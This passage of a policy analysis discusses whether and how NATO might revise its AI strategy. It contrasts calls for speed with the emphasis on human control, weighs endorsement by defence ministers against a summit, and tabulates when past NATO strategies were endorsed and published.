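NATO's senior figures also stress different things. Vandier warned in November that the alliance would lose a war "if we slow everything down". Cotidianul's *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului* reports that Secretary General Mark Rutte emphasised human control over decisions made with AI in a speech on 23 November. The two views are compatible, and a new text could include both. The hard part would be agreeing on how much time a person must have to check a machine's suggestion.

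Some governments may prefer to leave the strategy as it is, because negotiating new language on cyberattacks could also reopen debate over the existing language on bias or explainability. Adding a roadmap or new tests would be safer for them. NATO could also put AI requirements into its next round of defence planning, which will follow political guidance due in 2027.

NATO will not hold a summit in 2027, according to ICDS, so leaders will not have their usual occasion to endorse a new strategy that year. Defence ministers could endorse one instead, as they did with the first AI strategy in 2021 and NATO's first strategy on next-generation communication networks in June 2026. The networks strategy covers 5G, 6G and satellite links, which a warfighting cloud would need to move data between sensors, computers and troops. It also addresses the risk of relying on untrustworthy suppliers.

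NATO commonly publishes a version of a text after ministers have endorsed it, and it did so with the networks strategy. The defence ministers met on 18 June, and NATO released the strategy five months later, on 18 November (NATO, 2026). Other texts came out much sooner, such as the new strategy for cooperation with industry, which NATO published on 8 July, the day leaders endorsed it in Ankara.

| Strategy | Endorsed | Made public |
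|---|---|---|
| AI, first version | 21 October 2021 | 22 October 2021, in summary |
| AI, revised version | Washington summit, July 2024 | 10 July 2024, in summary |
| Communication networks | 18 June 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Cooperation with industry | 8 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 |

Both AI strategies became public almost immediately, so a third probably would too. But companies and researchers may have to wait months to read a policy that ministers have already endorsed, as happened with the networks strategy.
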